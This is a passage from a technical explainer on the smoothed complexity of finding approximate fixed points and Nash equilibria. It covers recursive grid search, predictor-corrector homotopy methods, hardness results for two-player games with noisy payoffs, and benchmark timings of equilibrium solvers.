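With noise, most points move by η + e instead. At r = 1/1024 there are about 1,840 grid points between −0.9 and 0.9, and nearly all of them survive if |η + e| is at most 2/1024. This happens with probability about 0.02, so the expected number of survivors is about 36. Halving r doubles the number of grid points and halves the probability, so the expected number stays the same.

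The same cancellation occurs in d dimensions. The grid has at most (7.5/r)^d points, and each survives with probability at most ((L + 1)r/σ)^d. The expected number of survivors is therefore at most

(7.5(L + 1)/σ)^d,

which does not depend on r. Each survivor leads to fewer than 18^d queries in the next round, so the expected total is at most

(135(L + 1)/σ)^d · log₂((L + 1)/ε),

with the logarithm rounded up. For constant L and σ, this is 2^O(d) · log(1/ε), compared with (1/ε)^O(d) for searching the whole grid. The table compares the two for d = 5. The rows with constants take L = 1 and σ = 0.1.

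| Queries for d = 5 | ε = 10^-6 | ε = 10^-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grid, (1/ε)^d | 10^30 | 10^60 |
| Recursive search, 2^d · log₂(1/ε) | 640 | 1,300 |
| Whole grid, with constants | 10^35 | 10^65 |
| Recursive search, with constants | 3 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^18 |

The figure of 640 is misleading, because the suppressed constant is raised to the fifth power. At a million queries per second, 3 × 10^18 queries would take about 95,000 years, although the bound is probably far from tight.

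The complexity also depends on the noise through the factor (1/σ)^d. We cannot solve a worst-case problem quickly by adding noise ourselves, because σ would have to be about as small as ε, which makes this factor about (1/ε)^d.

The exponential dependence on d is unavoidable. If we shrink Rubinstein's hard maps to fit inside the ball and shift them by a random vector of small constant length, any approximate fixed point of the shifted map is also one of the original map, with slightly larger error. Finding an approximate fixed point of the shifted map therefore still takes 2^Ω(d) queries.

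### The predictor-corrector method

The older homotopy method uses the maps sF, which send x to s · F(x). The map is F when s = 1, and when s = 0 it sends every point to the centre of the ball, so the centre is its fixed point. As s changes, the fixed points of sF trace out curves, and the method follows only the one that starts at the centre. Merrill and Eaves did something similar with labelled simplices, but here F is smooth, so the algorithm can use its derivatives.

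Each step has two parts. The predictor moves a short distance along the tangent to the curve, which leaves the point slightly off the curve. The corrector then applies Newton's method to the equation x = sF(x) to bring it back. In one dimension, the slope of the curve is

dx/ds = F(x) / (1 − sF′(x)).

For F(x) = cos x, four steps of 0.25 in s give:

| s | x after the predictor | x after the corrector | Exact x on the curve |
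|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2500 | 0.2427 | 0.2427 |
| 0.50 | 0.4716 | 0.4503 | 0.4502 |
| 0.75 | 0.6351 | 0.6134 | 0.6133 |
| 1.00 | 0.7562 | 0.7391 | 0.7391 |

In this example s can increase all the way, but in general the denominator 1 − sF′(x) can reach 0, and the curve may then turn back towards smaller s. The full method therefore treats s as another coordinate. It moves along the tangent in x and s together, and corrects at right angles to it.

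### What can go wrong on the curve

If two parts of the curve almost touch, the matrix of derivatives is close to losing rank there, the curve may bend sharply, and the steps have to be tiny. The curve may also be extremely long. In *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) construct maps for which the curve changes direction exponentially many times.

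Finding the particular fixed point at the end of the curve that a homotopy method follows is PSPACE-complete, even in three dimensions, so no algorithm can find it in polynomial time unless P = PSPACE. The same holds for the equilibria that the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds, and for a procedure by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten that uses a homotopy to decide which of a game's equilibria the players should expect. These results apply only to finding specific solutions, and the problem of finding any approximate fixed point is still in PPAD.

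Noise makes both problems unlikely. A point on the curve has d + 1 unknown coordinates, d for x and one for s. Lying on the curve imposes d conditions and a loss of rank imposes two more, for a total of d + 2, so we expect a random problem to have no point on the curve where the matrix loses rank. Attias and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − p, the smallest singular value of the matrix stays above p/C^d along the whole curve, for some constant C. This value measures how far the matrix is from losing rank.

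To bound the length, they divide the space of x and s into cells of width δ. There are about C^d/δ^(d+1) cells, and each contains a solution with probability at most C^d · δ^d, so the expected number of cells with a solution is of order 1/δ for fixed d. The length of the curve inside each cell is at most proportional to δ, so the factors of δ cancel, as r did in the search, and the expected total length is 2^O(d).

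With probability at least 1 − p, the method therefore finds a weak ε-approximate fixed point in time

2^O(d) · poly(1/p) / ε,

if the Lipschitz constants and the densities are suitably bounded. According to Attias and colleagues, this is the first explicit running time for a homotopy method on general smooth maps. Earlier theorems guaranteed only that the curve leads to a solution for almost every choice of parameters, although for systems of polynomial equations there were already polynomial bounds on the average running time.

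The assumptions are stronger than for the recursive search. The derivatives of F must also be Lipschitz, and the noise must affect them, for example through a random matrix D in F(x) = F₀(x) + Dx + e. The guarantee is also weaker. The bound on the running time grows like 1/ε instead of log(1/ε), because each step must be shorter than about ε so that the method can't jump over the end of the curve. The bound also contains a term of order 1/p², so it does not limit the expected running time, which rare and very slow runs could dominate.

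### Games with random costs

For games, the noise can be a random amount subtracted from a player's payoff for each action, whatever the others do. More generally, Attias and colleagues consider the list of every player's expected payoff from each action against the others' mixed strategies. With n players and m actions each, they require this list to have probability density at most M^(nm) for every strategy profile.

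Their algorithm first guesses which actions each player uses, for which there are at most 2^(nm) possibilities. For each guess, it searches a grid of probabilities and keeps a grid point only if

- all the actions that a player is supposed to use earn nearly the same,
- no other action earns noticeably more.

Each round halves both the grid step and the tolerance. If a guess leaves R probabilities free, the number of grid points grows by a factor of 2^R per round. The R payoff equalities make the bound on the probability of survival fall by the same factor. The expected number of payoff lists to compute is at most

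(CnM)^(nm) · (1 + log₂(4n/ε)),

again with the logarithm rounded up. For constant n and M this is 2^O(m) · log(1/ε).

This is better than Renegar's worst-case bound, but it improves only the polynomial factor over Lipton and Markakis's algebraic algorithm, which already achieves 2^O(m) without noise.

The bound also depends on the kind of noise. If every entry of the payoff table has its own independent noise, M can grow like m^((n−1)/2), and with two players the bound rises from 2^O(m) to m^O(m). The noise has less effect in this case because an action's expected payoff averages over the opponent's actions. If the opponent mixes evenly over 100 actions, the average of 100 independent errors is typically a tenth as large as a single error.

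### Two-player games that stay hard

Spielman and Teng conjectured that noise makes two-player games solvable in polynomial time. *Computing Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2006) showed that this is unlikely if the noise can be small. If noise changes every payoff by at most σ, an exact equilibrium of the perturbed game is a 2σ-Nash equilibrium of the original. For σ = 1/N^c, where N is the number of actions per player, finding a 2σ-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. An algorithm whose expected time is polynomial in N and 1/σ would therefore give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

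This argument does not extend to constant σ, because finding an approximate equilibrium with constant error is unlikely to be PPAD-hard. Chen, Deng and Teng conjectured that constant noise makes the problem easy. But *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding an exact equilibrium remains PPAD-hard, under randomized reductions, when every payoff has independent noise of some constant size.

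Their proof uses the averaging effect. They start with a hard game and replace each action with a large block of identical copies. If both players spread their probability over many copies, the independent noise nearly averages out, while the hard game's payoffs keep their full size because they are the same in every copy. Adding up the probabilities in each block then gives an approximate equilibrium of the hard game.

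The players might instead concentrate on a few copies where the noise happens to raise their payoffs. To prevent this, the proof adds a random zero-sum game with payoffs much larger than the noise. A pair of actions that is unusually good for one player in this game is unusually bad for the other, so with high probability every equilibrium spreads over many actions.

If all payoffs in a game are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the probability that it has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the game grows. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) cites a result by Bárány, Vempala and Vetta that random games usually have an equilibrium where each player uses only two actions. Trying all small sets of actions finds such an equilibrium in about N³ steps. An algorithm that is fast on random games may therefore rely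 on a property that games with a small amount of noise lack.

### Experience with real solvers

*Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2020) reports experiments by Kimmo Berg and Tuomas Sandholm with the "exclusion method", which resembles the recursive search. The method divides the strategy space into regions and discards those that cannot contain an equilibrium. The results below are for games with uniformly random payoffs and a 15-minute limit.

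| Players | Actions each | Free probabilities | Median time in seconds | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.02 | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.48 | 8% |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.2 | 1% |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 87 | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 589 | 46% |
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 900 (the limit) | 100% |

These times are far shorter than the theoretical bounds, but they rise steeply with the number of free probabilities, which is the dimension of the search. This is consistent with a running time that is exponential in the dimension even when the payoffs are random.

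Path-following was much faster than the exclusion method on nine classes of structured games with three players and three actions each. A homotopy method from the Gambit software package took between 0.05 and 0.24 seconds on average, a simplicial method took at most 0.67 seconds, and the exclusion method took between 3 seconds and almost ten hours. The smoothed bounds would suggest the opposite order, since the exclusion method's recursive search has the better dependence on ε. But they are upper bounds with very large constants, so they do not determine which method is faster on a given game.

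The exclusion method solved all of these structured games. The homotopy method failed on at most 3% of the games in eight of the classes, but on 30% of the games about price competition between firms. In these pricing games, the seller with the lowest price often takes the whole market, which produces many tied payoffs. The ties may have caused the failures. Random noise would break them, so a theorem about perturbed games would not cover games with such ties.

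Larger games are still difficult. Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025) write in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* that classical methods often suffer from rounding errors and scale poorly. Their solver, which also discards regions of the search space, outperforms earlier methods that are guaranteed to find an equilibrium. It cannot solve large games, mainly because the payoff table is too big to write down.

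Boodaghians and colleagues note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm for two-player games performs much better in practice than in the worst case. Smoothed analysis explained a similar gap for the simplex algorithm but has not explained this one, and their theorem makes such an explanation based on independent payoff noise unlikely. However, the theorem gives little reason to expect difficulty in games of ordinary size, because its construction turns a hard game with b actions into one with b^100 actions, so ten actions become 10^100.
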